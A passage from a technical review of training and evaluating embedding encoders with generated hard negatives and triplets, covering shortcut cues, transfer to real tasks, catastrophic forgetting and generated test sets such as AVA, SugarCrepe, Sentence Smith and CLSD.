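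$$\frac{s(q,d)}{\tau}=\log\frac{p_{\text{pos}}(d\mid q)}{p_{\text{neg}}(d\mid q)}$$

Any feature more common among negatives than positives lowers the score, even if it is unrelated to relevance. Rough writing is such a feature on MS MARCO, and machine writing would be one if the negatives were generated.

The effect could be large. Suppose an encoder can recognise machine-like text, and that 1% of positives and 3 of every 18 negatives look machine-written. For texts that are otherwise equal, the ratio is 0.06 if they look machine-written and 1.19 if they look human. The logarithms of these ratios differ by about 3, which at a temperature of 0.05 is a similarity gap of 0.15, three times the gap between the positive and the hard negative in the earlier example. A real encoder is less flexible and would probably learn a smaller penalty.

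The nearest evidence comes from images and video, where researchers have deliberately trained retrieval models to rank generated items lower. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) found that text-to-image retrieval models favour AI-generated pictures. Its remedy adds training examples that teach the model to prefer a real picture to a generated one for the same caption, and the more often training includes them, the lower the models rank generated pictures. *Generative Ghost* (2025) applies a similar method to video. In both methods, the generated items match the caption. Hard negatives, by contrast, are supposed to be irrelevant, so an encoder can learn to reject them for that reason and may learn less about their source.

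A developer could test this directly with few resources by training one encoder on mined negatives and another on a mixture of mined and generated ones, then comparing how they rank human and machine-written text in the paired collections that Huang and colleagues used. The developer could train a third encoder on the same mixture after using the generator to rewrite the positives. If machine style causes the bias, the second encoder should rank human text higher relative to machine text than the first does, and rewriting the positives should remove most of the difference.

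Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal this bias, because a penalty on machine-written text does not affect rankings when people wrote every document. In a company archive where AI assistants draft half the documents, however, the encoder might rank a correct machine-written answer below a weaker human-written one. The penalty might also cancel the opposite bias from MS MARCO, but a developer would have to measure the result to know.

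The risk should be lower when one model writes the whole triplet, because the positive and the negative then come from the same source. Some risk remains because the model may write the two differently, as GPT-4 Turbo did when it added explanations of irrelevance to some negatives.

### Testing candidates without the query

Developers can look for the shortcut before they train an encoder. Huang and colleagues define the cues behind it as properties of a passage that are largely independent of the query. A classifier that never sees the query should therefore be able to find them. This suggests a candidate-only probe, which works as follows:

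1. Take the positives and negatives from the training triplets and discard the queries.
2. Split the texts into a training and a test part, keeping all texts from one query in the same part.
3. Train a small classifier to predict from the text alone whether it was a positive or a negative.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part, with equal numbers of each so that guessing scores 50%.

Relevance is a relation between a query and a text, so a classifier that sees only the text has little legitimate basis for judging relevance. If it is still right 90% of the time, an encoder could also separate most of the pairs without using the query.

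The result should be compared with a baseline from mined negatives, because those differ from positives too. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, the perplexity difference that Huang and colleagues measured would let a classifier label about 54% of MS MARCO texts correctly from perplexity alone. A classifier that reads the full text would probably do better. The rise in accuracy above the mined-negative baseline measures the leakage that generated negatives add.

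With in-batch negatives, the probe should find nothing, because every passage in the batch is a positive for its own query and a negative for all the others, so its label can't be predicted from its text alone. For the same reason, in-batch negatives leave so little source bias and should prevent the collapse to zero.

A high score shows that a shortcut exists, but an encoder may not use it. To check, a developer can replace the query in each triplet with one from an unrelated triplet and have the trained encoder score both texts against it. Neither text is relevant to the new query, so the encoder should score the original positive higher about half the time. If it does this much more often with generated negatives than with mined ones, it is relying on something other than the query.

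A low score is less conclusive. The classifier may be too weak, or the cue may depend on the query, as when generated negatives repeat the query's wording more often than positives do. The clusters that Zhang and colleagues found are a crude version of this probe. Their repair cut the share of isolated negatives to 3%, but a trained classifier might still recognise many of the others. The encoder apparently could recognise them, since even with CausalNeg the generated negatives eventually lost most of their weight in the loss.

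## Whether gains on generated triplets carry over to other tasks

An encoder that has learned a shortcut will do well on new triplets from the same source, because the shortcut works on those too. To find out whether it has learned anything more useful, the test has to differ from the training data, and published tests vary widely in how much they do. Suppose a developer tunes an encoder on generated triplets about bridges, in which every negative gives a wrong date. Four things could be new in the test:

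| What is new | Example | What a good score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Triplets about other bridges | Memorising particular texts |
| Subject matter | Triplets about medicines | Relying on the vocabulary of one field |
| Generator or kind of edit | Negatives from another model, or negatives with the wrong place | Relying on one generator's habits or one kind of error |
| Task | Searching a real archive | A skill that only helps with triplets |

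A new generator also tests for the authorship cues that Zhang and colleagues found.

### New items from the same recipe

In *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution*, Narayana, Srivardhani and Konda (2026) used test triplets that differ from the training triplets only in the businesses and people they describe. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same business or person. Narayana and colleagues invented 613 businesses and people for training and another 200 for testing, and made ten triplets from each. The positive abbreviates or reformats the anchor's record, and the negative usually changes the name or address.

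A triplet counted as correct if the positive's similarity to the anchor exceeded the negative's by at least 0.30. Tuning raised the share of correct triplets from 15% to 93% for BGE-base and from 38% to 83% for MiniLM, a smaller encoder. However, 0.30 was also the margin in the training loss, so this score is the share of test triplets with zero loss.

The printed examples suggest that a model could improve on these triplets more easily by learning their repeated patterns than by learning about identity. In all five business examples for BGE-base, the positive misspells "Society" as "Socety" and the negative moves the firm to a "Central District" in another country. After tuning, BGE-base gave these negatives similarities of −0.25 to −0.35, compared with 0.59 to 0.67 for the five negatives about people. Three of those five end in the placeholder "Different City, Different Region". Some labels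 are also hard to justify. "Socety" counts as a harmless typo, but in the examples for MiniLM, "Cenuay" counts as a different company from "Cenquay".

Narayana and colleagues checked their data for repeated patterns, but these examples suggest that some remained. They also acknowledge that they did not test real company records or a complete matching system.

### AVA: new subject matter and real tasks

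A much larger study, *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?*, tested encoders on new subject matter and different tasks. Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer (2026) built a set of triplets named AVA from 163 ontologies. An ontology is a formal description of a field's concepts and their relations, for example that an online gaming account is a kind of online account.

For each concept, they collected the other concepts within two links of it and kept groups of 3 to 20 concepts. They then used the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write five triplets per group. The anchor is a fact from the ontology, the positive is a paraphrase of it, and the negative is a false statement that keeps most of the anchor's words. After they removed duplicates and triplets whose positive and negative were nearly identical, 171,007 triplets remained.

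Each ontology's triplets went entirely into either the training set (153,211 triplets) or the test set (17,796), except for about 148 triplets about general concepts that several ontologies share. The test ontologies had fewer than 100 concept labels in common with the training ontologies. The subject matter of the test set is therefore largely new, but the same generator and prompt produced both sets.

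The best of 24 untuned encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, had a triplet accuracy of 0.739, though it comes from the same model family as the generator. MPNET-base, a popular encoder in this field, scored 0.636 before tuning and 0.985 after tuning with the ordinary triplet loss. Babaei Giglou and colleagues also tried a hyperbolic loss, which measures distance in a curved space that suits hierarchies, and a loss adapted from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the encoder's preferences with those of a frozen copy.

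They then applied the tuned encoders to two ontology engineering tasks. Taxonomy discovery means finding a concept's parent, and ontology alignment means finding the equivalent concept in another ontology.

| Test of MPNET-base | Untuned | Triplet loss | Hyperbolic loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Triplet accuracy** | 0.636 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.876 |
| **Taxonomy discovery, recall@10** | | | | |
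| Gene Ontology | 0.183 | 0.115 | 0.166 | 0.016 |
| Schema.org | 0.340 | 0.312 | 0.358 | 0.058 |
| SWEET (earth science) | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.117 | 0.010 |
| OBI (biomedical investigations) | 0.229 | 0.185 | 0.231 | 0.028 |
| Plant Ontology | 0.327 | 0.267 | 0.329 | 0.048 |
| **Ontology alignment, recall@1** | | | | |
| ENVO and SWEET | 0.611 | 0.622 | 0.626 | 0.468 |
| Mouse and human anatomy | 0.856 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.662 |
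| Two materials-science ontologies | 0.315 | 0.358 | 0.354 | 0.156 |
| YAGO and Wikidata | 0.898 | 0.905 | 0.931 | 0.530 |

With the ordinary triplet loss, average recall in finding parent concepts (taxonomy recall) fell from 0.239 to 0.196, with drops on all five ontologies. It fell most on the Gene Ontology, even though that is one of the 163 sources and the encoder may have trained on its facts. The hyperbolic loss left the average almost unchanged, at 0.240. Average alignment recall rose from 0.670 to 0.681 with the triplet loss and to 0.696 with the hyperbolic loss.

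The DPO results are the clearest reason not to rely on triplet accuracy. The encoder tuned with DPO found hardly any parent concepts in the Gene Ontology, yet its triplet accuracy was higher than that of any untuned encoder.

These results don't prove that generated negatives caused the damage. The losses as described use one negative per anchor and no in-batch negatives, so nothing in training keeps unrelated texts apart. Babaei Giglou and colleagues also didn't train a comparison encoder on mined or random negatives. Running the same triplets with InfoNCE and in-batch negatives would help separate the effect of the data from that of the loss.

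### The reversed-overlap shortcut

AVA's negatives share more words with the anchor than its positives do. If this holds for most triplets, choosing the candidate with less overlap will usually be right. That would undermine Babaei Giglou and colleagues' conclusion that an encoder can't solve the triplets by lexical overlap and "must learn something about relational structure".

One of their anchors is "An online gaming account is a subclass of an online account", and its negative is "An online gaming account is a subclass of an agent". Another anchor in the same list, "An online gaming account is a specific type of online accounts", is a paraphrase and can serve as the positive. Overlap can be measured by dividing the number of distinct words that two sentences share by the number that appear in either:

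- The anchor and the negative share 8 of 9 words, an overlap of 0.89.
- The anchor and the positive share 7 of 11 words, an overlap of 0.64.

Choosing the lower overlap gives the right answer, and it requires no knowledge of accounts or subclasses.

The scores of untuned encoders suggest that reversing an encoder's choices would often raise its accuracy on generated triplets. Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B had a triplet accuracy of 0.217, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It still separates positives from negatives, so reversing its choices would give about 0.78, higher than any untuned encoder scored. On the hard part of the test set, where the negative's words almost match the anchor's, 21 of the 24 untuned encoders scored below 0.5. Reversing Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B's choices there would raise its score from 0.135 to about 0.86.

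The cleaning step probably strengthens the shortcut, because it removed triplets whose positive and negative had very similar wording. If the negative in a remaining triplet nearly matches the anchor's wording, the positive must usually be worded differently from both.

An encoder can't follow this rule of favouring low overlap in every case, because it gives identical texts identical vectors, so an exact copy of the anchor always has a similarity of 1. But it could get similar results by weighting the names of concepts heavily and ignoring the words that connect them. In all three negatives that Babaei Giglou and colleagues list as examples, the relation stays the same and only the second concept changes. An encoder that ignored the relation would get all three right, but it would also treat "is a subclass of" and "has nothing in common with" as near synonyms.

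This would help explain the results on real tasks. An encoder that moves a sentence far away whenever one concept replaces a related one may also push parent and child concepts apart, which makes taxonomy discovery harder. Alignment depends more on recognising different wordings of the same concept, which the positives teach. Some AVA negatives reverse or replace the relation, so an encoder that ignores the relation would get them wrong, but Babaei Giglou and colleagues don't report accuracy for each kind of error.

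The tuned encoders scored well above 0.78, so they may have learned more than reversed overlap. But the high scores alone don't show that they learned about relations. A developer could measure how well the overlap rule works on the whole test set just by counting words.

### New edits in image-text encoders

Researchers who train encoders for images and captions met this problem earlier. CLIP, the best-known of these encoders, maps images and texts to vectors in the same space, so that a picture lies close to its caption. It often fails to distinguish captions that differ in one detail, such as "brown grass" and "blue grass". Researchers usually address this by fine-tuning CLIP with altered captions as hard negatives.

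Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found that the tests of this ability were badly flawed. Simple rules that swapped, replaced or shuffled words had produced most of the wrong captions, such as "The grass is eating the horse". Two models given only the captions, one rating plausibility and the other grammar, beat 17 versions of CLIP on nine of ten benchmark tasks.

Their replacement benchmark, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 image-caption tests. ChatGPT wrote fluent, plausible wrong captions, and people removed those that still fitted the image. The researchers then balanced the set so that neither plausibility scores nor grammar scores would indicate which caption was right. For each test they kept in which the right caption was more plausible, they kept another in which the wrong caption was more plausible by a similar amount, and they did the same for grammar.

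They also tuned CLIP on one kind of rule-written edit at a time, and the results show how far the gains carry over to other kinds of edit and to another generator. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with CLIP tuned on the same images without hard negatives.

| Edit used in tuning | Same edit, made by rules | Average of three other edits, made by rules | Same edit, written by ChatGPT |
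|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a word | +17.5 | +23.4 | +3.5 |
| Swapping two words | +25.7 | +15.4 | +5.4 |
| Adding a negation | +38.4 | +0.5 | not in SugarCrepe |

Training on replaced or swapped words helped with other edits made by rules, but much less with edits made by ChatGPT. The encoders seem to have learned mostly to detect the odd sentences that rules produce. For swapped words, a ceiling on the scores can't explain the difference, because the comparison encoder scored about 70% on both the rule-made and ChatGPT versions. Training on negations helped with almost nothing else, probably because the word "not" was enough to identify the negative.

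Even the smaller gains may overstate the improvement. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, examined 17 benchmarks and found that SugarCrepe, too, can be solved without the image. A captioning model given only the two captions chose correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for CLIP with the image. One remaining cue was length. When the wrong caption added an object or attribute, a language model was right more than 90% of the time just by choosing the caption with the higher total probability, which tends to be the shorter one.

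The grammar model that had filtered SugarCrepe scored 52.7%, close to guessing. Two closely related models scored about 68%, and a different one 79.5%. Balancing a benchmark against one model therefore stops that model from using the cue, but other models still can. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source and using several of each. A newer benchmark, in *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026), keeps only wrong captions that a language model rates about as likely as the right ones, then balances the set against three text-only models. This deals with the known cues, but another model could still use new ones.

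### Hard positives

A tuned encoder may score a wrong caption lower because its meaning changed or only because its wording did. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* using hard positives, small edits that keep the meaning. For the caption "brown grass", "blue grass" is a hard negative and "chestnut grass" is a hard positive.

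Kamath and colleagues made hard positives for 56,191 test cases by replacing words or changing their order. An encoder passes the stricter version of the test if both correct captions score above the wrong one. They call the encoder brittle if the wrong caption scores between the two correct ones. SVLC and DAC-LLM are versions of CLIP tuned on hard negatives in earlier work, and the last two rows show encoders that Kamath and colleagues trained. All figures are percentages for the cases with replaced words.

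| Encoder | Original beats negative | Both correct captions beat negative | Brittle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 39.9 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| Hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 |

DAC-LLM is 26 points better than CLIP on the usual measure but only two points better on the stricter test. It gave hard positives an average similarity of 0.131, slightly lower than the 0.134 it gave hard negatives.

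Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where every small edit makes the caption wrong, so an encoder can succeed by learning to spot edits. Adding hard positives, which are edited captions that are still correct, breaks this pattern. In their own encoder, it raised the stricter score by 2.3 points and reduced brittleness by 4.1 points, but lowered the usual measure by 4.9 points. The benefit was smaller for reordered captions, where brittleness stayed slightly above CLIP's.

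The damage from hard negatives is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The paper reports that brittleness rose after tuning in almost all cases, but its table shows a rise in 10 of 14 comparisons for earlier encoders. The paper's own encoder, tuned with hard negatives alone, also beat CLIP by nine points on the stricter test. So tuning on hard negatives taught encoders something about meaning, though usually much less than the standard scores implied.

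Hard positives have to cover each kind of edit. Training with hard positives made only by replacing words gave 55.6% on the stricter test for reordered captions, compared with 60.5% for training with hard negatives and no hard positives. Ordinary paraphrases are not a reliable substitute. Adding them to SVLC's training reduced brittleness on replaced words from 39.9% to 29.8% but slightly increased it on reordered captions. It also lowered the usual accuracy on both.

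AVA has a similar imbalance because its positives are free rewordings and its negatives are close edits. A hard positive for the gaming-account example would be "An online gaming account is a subtype of an online account". If a tuned encoder scored this below the sentence about an agent, it would be reacting to the edit. Adding such sentences to the training positives would also weaken the reversed-overlap shortcut, because close edits would no longer almost always be negatives.

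Later work supports using more than one positive. SugarCrepe++ extends SugarCrepe with a second correct caption in different words. Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, found that several encoders with large gains on SugarCrepe did worse than untuned CLIP on SugarCrepe++. In their own method, CLIC, one hard negative raised the SugarCrepe score but not the SugarCrepe++ score, which rose only after they added several positives and a loss term that gives reordered captions similar vectors.

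### Better discrimination without better ranking

Text encoders can also become much better at rejecting specific errors without retrieving better results. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) tuned an MPNet encoder on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms and definitions from two dictionaries. They trained otherwise matching versions with and without rule-generated hard negatives, such as negated definitions.

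For concepts not in the training data, a correct definition scored above a negated one 52.8% of the time without hard negatives, hardly better than guessing, and 98.4% of the time with them. But with hard negatives, the share of terms whose definition appeared in the top ten search results fell slightly, from 65.7% to 65.1%.

The test items were new, but the kinds of edit were the same as in training, so the encoder may again have reached 0.984 by learning to spot those edits. Even a real improvement might not show up in the search results, because a dictionary contains few negated definitions for an encoder to reject. Hard negatives like these are most useful for deciding whether two texts mean the same thing, or for searching a collection with similar near misses.

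Subject matter limited the gains more than the negatives did. On DBpedia, a database with terse labels such as "deathPlace", dictionary training raised recall@10 from 0.608 to 0.649, while 300 training steps on DBpedia's own data raised it to 0.845. Mohr and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences, such as 0.657 against 0.651, mean little.

### Real tasks that improved

The strongest evidence that gains carry over comes from difficult questions whose useful documents don't answer them directly, as when a maths problem calls for a particular theorem. In *ReasonIR*, Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter encoder for such questions on about 1.4 million public examples and 345,000 generated ones. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the queries and, in a separate step, a hard negative for each. Negatives written in the same step as the queries tended to be short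 and easy.

They tested the encoder on BRIGHT, a benchmark of reasoning-heavy questions in 12 subjects, from biology to coding. The table gives nDCG@10, multiplied by 100.

| Training data | Original questions | Questions rewritten by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 19.6 | 27.1 |
| With generated hard queries | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| With generated long queries | 23.2 | 28.0 |
| With long and easy queries | 22.3 | 27.9 |
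| With long and hard queries | 24.4 | 29.9 |

A gain of 4.8 points on a different task is substantial. Some of the training material overlaps with the test material, because the documents behind the hard queries come from BRIGHT's own collection. But the long queries, whose documents Llama generated, account for more of the gain.

The encoder also helped language models answer exam questions using documents from a separate collection. Accuracy rose from 71.1% without retrieval to 75.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and from 31.3% to 38.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The GPQA gain is harder to interpret because retrievers with higher BRIGHT scores did not always lead to higher GPQA accuracy. GritLM scored 20.9 on BRIGHT and Contriever only 11.1, but GPQA accuracy was 32.3% with GritLM and 36.4% with Contriever.

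None of the training mixtures in the table isolates the effect of the negatives. The negatives for the easy and hard queries came from the same procedure, yet adding the easy queries lowered the score from 23.2 to 22.3. This suggests that the difficulty of the queries mattered more than having generated negatives. The set-up also avoided some of AVA's problems, because Shao and colleagues used in-batch negatives as well as generated ones, and four-fifths of their training data was public.

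*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) compares kinds of negative on a practical task, estimating how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Average AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, was 0.679 with untuned encoders, 0.650 after tuning without negatives, 0.705 with answers to other questions as negatives, and 0.759 with wrong answers to the same question. The task requires distinguishing answers that share a topic but disagree on the facts, and the hard negatives train the encoder to do this. The comparison supports using carefully chosen near misses, but it doesn't show that generated ones work better than mined ones.

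Results on ordinary retrieval are harder to predict. Sinha reports that adding BM25 or cross-encoder negatives to generated ones clearly improved performance on BEIR. But for three of the four generators, combining all three kinds performed worse than using generated negatives alone. Wischounig and colleagues conclude from other work that training on varied query types improves generalisation. They also cite an argument against using synthetic data in narrow fields unless real data are very scarce.

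### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Tuning on any narrow data can also damage abilities that an encoder already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data* (2025), six rounds of training on question pairs from Quora improved precision on Quora by 22% but reduced it by 8% on medical questions. Lighter training on the same data improved the medical result by 4%.

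*When Fine-Tuning Fails* (2025) reports that further training on MS MARCO with hard negatives lowered the performance of every encoder tested. The paper suggests that the original model had already seen a lot of MS MARCO, so the new negatives disrupted what it had learned. A developer who sees a drop after tuning on generated triplets therefore needs to compare it with a run of the same length on real data before blaming the generator.

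Mohr and colleagues found that training a text encoder on dictionary pairs made it worse at finding paraphrases of noun phrases. Before tuning, it ranked the right paraphrase in the top ten 70.4% of the time. This fell to 65.5% after training without hard negatives and 62.3% with them. Another set-up with hard negatives scored 65.6%, so most of the loss seems to come from the dictionary training itself.

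The broadest tests of forgetting are on image-text encoders. Peleg and colleagues compared several tuned versions of CLIP on tasks that don't involve altered captions. ImageNet accuracy measures how often the encoder correctly names the main object in a photograph. The retrieval columns give recall@5 on COCO, a set of captioned photographs. TripletCLIP's negatives are captions written by a language model, with images generated to match them.

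| Encoder | SugarCrepe, replaced words | SugarCrepe++, replaced words | ImageNet | Finding a caption for an image | Finding an image for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0 | 69.5 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 54.6 |
| DAC-LLM | 89.4 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 63.3 | 58.1 |
| TripletCLIP | 88.0 | 73.5 | 54.8 | 72.3 | 56.8 |
| CLIC (trained on RedCaps) | 84.8 | 76.0 | 62.3 | 76.0 | 59.5 |

DAC-LLM has the highest SugarCrepe score in the table and the lowest scores on SugarCrepe++, ImageNet and finding captions for images. TripletCLIP improved on SugarCrepe++ for replaced words but lost 8.5 points on ImageNet. All three tuned encoders became better at finding images for captions, so a developer who measured only that task would have missed the losses elsewhere.

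CLIC shows that forgetting is largely avoidable. Peleg and colleagues trained only CLIP's text encoder and used ordinary image-caption pairs at every second training step. Kamath and colleagues also report no overall loss on standard classification and retrieval tests after training with hard negatives and hard positives.

Mixing ordinary and difficult examples can give a text encoder similar protection. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026), which tests how well encoders follow instructions in a query, describes adding specially made hard negatives to only half of the training examples to preserve normal retrieval, because InfoNCE weights hard negatives heavily. Training lasted for one pass through the data at a very low learning rate of 0.000001.

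## Whether generated triplets can test an encoder

Researchers also use generated triplets purely as tests. They write or edit texts to target one weakness, such as ignoring negation, and check how existing encoders handle them. An average score over dozens of benchmark datasets won't reveal such a weakness unless those datasets contain texts that trigger it.

Most of these triplets have the same form as AVA's: an anchor, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that keeps most of its words but changes the meaning. One example is from Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith* (a different team from the one behind SyNeg):

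- **Anchor:** "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it."
- **Paraphrase:** "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it."
- **Distractor:** "But you don't need to get somebody like Warren to do it."

The anchor and the distractor share 10 of 11 distinct words, while the anchor and the paraphrase share 4 of 15. If an encoder gives the paraphrase a similarity of 0.78 to the anchor and the distractor 0.90, it fails this triplet.

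### Editing a graph of the sentence's meaning

Sentence Smith changes a sentence's meaning by rule but leaves the wording to a neural network:

1. A parser converts the sentence into a graph that records who did what to whom.
2. A rule makes one of five edits. It negates part of the sentence, swaps two nodes, deletes a detail, replaces a word with its opposite, or replaces a word with a broader term, such as "animal" for "snake".
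3. A text generator turns the edited graph back into a sentence.
4. A model trained to detect contradictions compares the new sentence with the original. The tool keeps the sentence only if the model is more than 90% confident that the two conflict.

Li and colleagues applied this to two collections of paraphrases and tested 29 encoders. The first collection, PAWS, provided 1,737 triplets with paraphrases that stay close to the original wording (average word overlap 0.90). The second provided 11,456 triplets with freer paraphrases written by ChatGPT (average overlap 0.40). The table gives triplet accuracy in percent for six of the encoders, and their ranks among all 29.

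| Encoder | Close paraphrases | Free paraphrases | Rank on the triplets | Rank on MTEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 95.5 | 82.0 | 1 | 16 |
| ember-v1 | 96.0 | 76.0 | 2 | 5 |
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 91.1 | 70.4 | 7 | 2 |
| LaBSE | 97.3 | 55.3 | 16 | 24 |
| cde-small-v1 | 88.4 | 57.2 | 19 | 1 |
| komninos | 91.4 | 32.6 | 29 | 25 |

The last encoder, komninos, averages word vectors and ignores word order. It passed 91% of the triplets with close paraphrases, so an encoder can solve most of them using word overlap alone. With free paraphrases it passed 33%, and five other encoders also did worse than guessing. The paraphrase therefore affects a triplet's difficulty as much as the distractor does.

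Using both collections also helps show whether an encoder relies on word overlap. An encoder that favours high overlap does badly on the free paraphrases, and one that has learned to favour low overlap, the shortcut that AVA allows, would probably do badly on the close paraphrases.

Distractors with an opposite word fooled encoders 31% of the time, compared with 29% for negation, 21% for swaps, 10% for deletions and 9% for broader terms. The low rate for broader terms may be due to the filter. Replacing "snake" with "animal" doesn't normally contradict the original sentence, so the few such distractors that pass the filter probably contain larger changes. Li and colleagues instead suggest that broader terms rarely fool encoders because they change the meaning only subtly. That is less likely, since a subtle change should make a distractor harder to reject.

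### Asking a language model for misleading sentences

A simpler method is to ask a language model for the distractors. *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (Michail, Clematide and Sennrich, 2025) does this for German and French news, in a test called Cross-Lingual Semantic Discrimination (CLSD). GPT-4 wrote four distractors for each sentence, similar in wording but different in meaning. The encoder receives the sentence's translation in the other language and has to rank the original sentence above all four distractors, so guessing would score 20%.

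In one example, a German party adopts its programme for the European elections. One distractor changes these to national elections, and another says the party rejects the programme.

LaBSE, the encoder built for translation, ranked the true match first 94.4% of the time on average across the four test sets, which contain 18,928 distractors. Four other multilingual encoders scored between 87.1% and 91.6%. But LaBSE came only 16th on the Sentence Smith triplets. The positives may explain the difference, because a professional translation follows the original more closely than a ChatGPT paraphrase does. An encoder chosen by one of these tests could therefore do badly on the other.

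Michail and colleagues also machine-translated all the texts into English before encoding them. This lowered LaBSE's score to 91.8% but raised multilingual-e5-base's from 87.1% to 90.8%. They read 279 cases where LaBSE failed only after translation and found that the translator had usually replaced a specific term with a broader English word, which made the true match and the distractor more alike.

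Prompting gives less control than editing a graph. Some of GPT-4's distractors change one word, while others change the city, the weekday and the direction of the stock market. In pairs that differ by one word, changing a name lowered similarity more than changing any other kind of word, so distractors with new names are probably the easiest to reject.

### Testing every layer of a model

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) asked at what depth a model's embeddings start to reflect shared meaning rather than shared words. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer's output can serve as an embedding. The team tested every layer of two encoders and of several general language models from the Llama and Gemma families.

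Their scoring rule is stricter than triplet accuracy. With *a* for the anchor, *p* for the paraphrase, *x* for the distractor and *d* for the distance between two vectors, a model passes a triplet only if

$$d(a,p)<\min\{d(a,x),\,d(p,x)\}$$

The anchor and the paraphrase must be the closest of the three pairs, so random guessing scores 33%. Suppose a model places the anchor 0.20 from the paraphrase and 0.25 from the distractor, but places the paraphrase 0.15 from the distractor. The model passes the usual test, which compares only the two distances from the anchor, but fails this one because the paraphrase is closer to the distractor than to the anchor.

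The triplets came from two existing datasets:

- **CounterFact** (5,000 samples) mostly changes names. An anchor that begins "Justin Fleming was originally from" has the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and a distractor about Andrew Durante.
- **SugarCrepe++** (4,752 samples) changes objects, attributes or relations in captions. In one distractor, a child who "holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" looks at the spoon and holds the cupcake instead.

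Both encoders were nearly perfect on CounterFact in their upper layers. On SugarCrepe++ they did best when the main object changed and much worse when only an attribute or a relation changed. The general language models often confused paraphrases with distractors, particularly in their middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues present these results as curves without a table of scores, so the exact gaps are hard to state.

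They found the same weakness in BERTScore, a common automatic measure of summary quality that compares word embeddings. For each of 500 news articles, a language model wrote a text that reused the article's words but was about something else. BERTScore rated this text at least as highly as the real summary for 64% of the articles.

### Paraphrased questions as distractors

A paraphrase of the query can be the distractor when the encoder's task is to find something else. If a user asks "What is the capital of Peru?", a search for answers shouldn't return "Which city is Peru's capital?", even though the two questions mean the same thing. Many current encoders accept an instruction with the query, such as "Retrieve the answer to the question", which should specify what kind of text to retrieve.

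*Your Prompt Should Do More* tests whether eight encoders follow these instructions. It adds paraphrases of each query, written by GPT-5.4-mini, to the texts being searched, and measures recall@1, the share of queries for which the right text ranks first. On a set of science exam questions, the highest recall@1 of any encoder with any instruction fell from 0.214 to 0.062. On a translation-finding task, two encoders stayed above 0.95 in their best language, while the other six fell to between 0.25 and 0.67.

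The researchers then fine-tuned one encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, separately for each task, using such paraphrases as negatives. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The translation scores are averages over eight languages.

| Task | Version | No distractors | Unrelated queries added | Paraphrased queries added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Before | 0.724 | 0.685 | 0.014 |
| SQuAD | After | 0.706 | 0.702 | 0.470 |
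| Translation | Before | 0.844 | 0.769 | 0.102 |
| Translation | After | 0.837 | 0.833 | 0.569 |

The control run is evidence that the negatives caused this gain. Recall with paraphrased queries stayed flat after training on the same data without the paraphrases as negatives. Scores on the English MTEB hardly changed after training with these negatives.

The improvement barely carried over to new questions, though. On the science exam questions, the encoder tuned on SQuAD still almost never ranked the right answer above the paraphrase, and its recall@1 rose only from 0.000 to 0.003. Even without distractors, its recall@1 before tuning was only 0.059, so the test leaves little room for improvement.

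Recall@1 may also overstate how serious the original failure was for a user. Before tuning, the right SQuAD paragraph was in the top five for 78% of queries when paraphrases were present. A person who reads five results would often have found it, but a system that uses only the top result would not.

### Wrong labels, shifted paraphrases and repeated edits

A triplet test is valid only if the paraphrase is closer in meaning to the anchor than the distractor is. For Sentence Smith, two people compared 200 distractors with the original sentences and judged that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of cases. For CLSD, Michail and colleagues read 200 distractors in each language and accepted more than 98%.

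CLSD uses four distractors per sentence, so if 2% of distractors are faulty and the faults are independent, about 8% of sentences have at least one. LaBSE's total error rate was 5.6%, so faulty labels could account for some of its remaining errors, and small differences between the best encoders mean little. One distractor that caused an encoder error replaced "project" with "idea" in the claim that Europe is more than a "project". A search system that confused these two sentences would do little harm.

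A correct label also doesn't guarantee that the triplet tests the intended skill. Sentence Smith's text generator sometimes damages names. For example, it turned the minister David Willetts into "David Blankts" in a distractor meant to test antonyms. An encoder could reject this sentence because of the name alone. The human judges found the edited sentences less fluent than the originals in 34% to 45% of cases, which gives encoders another possible cue.

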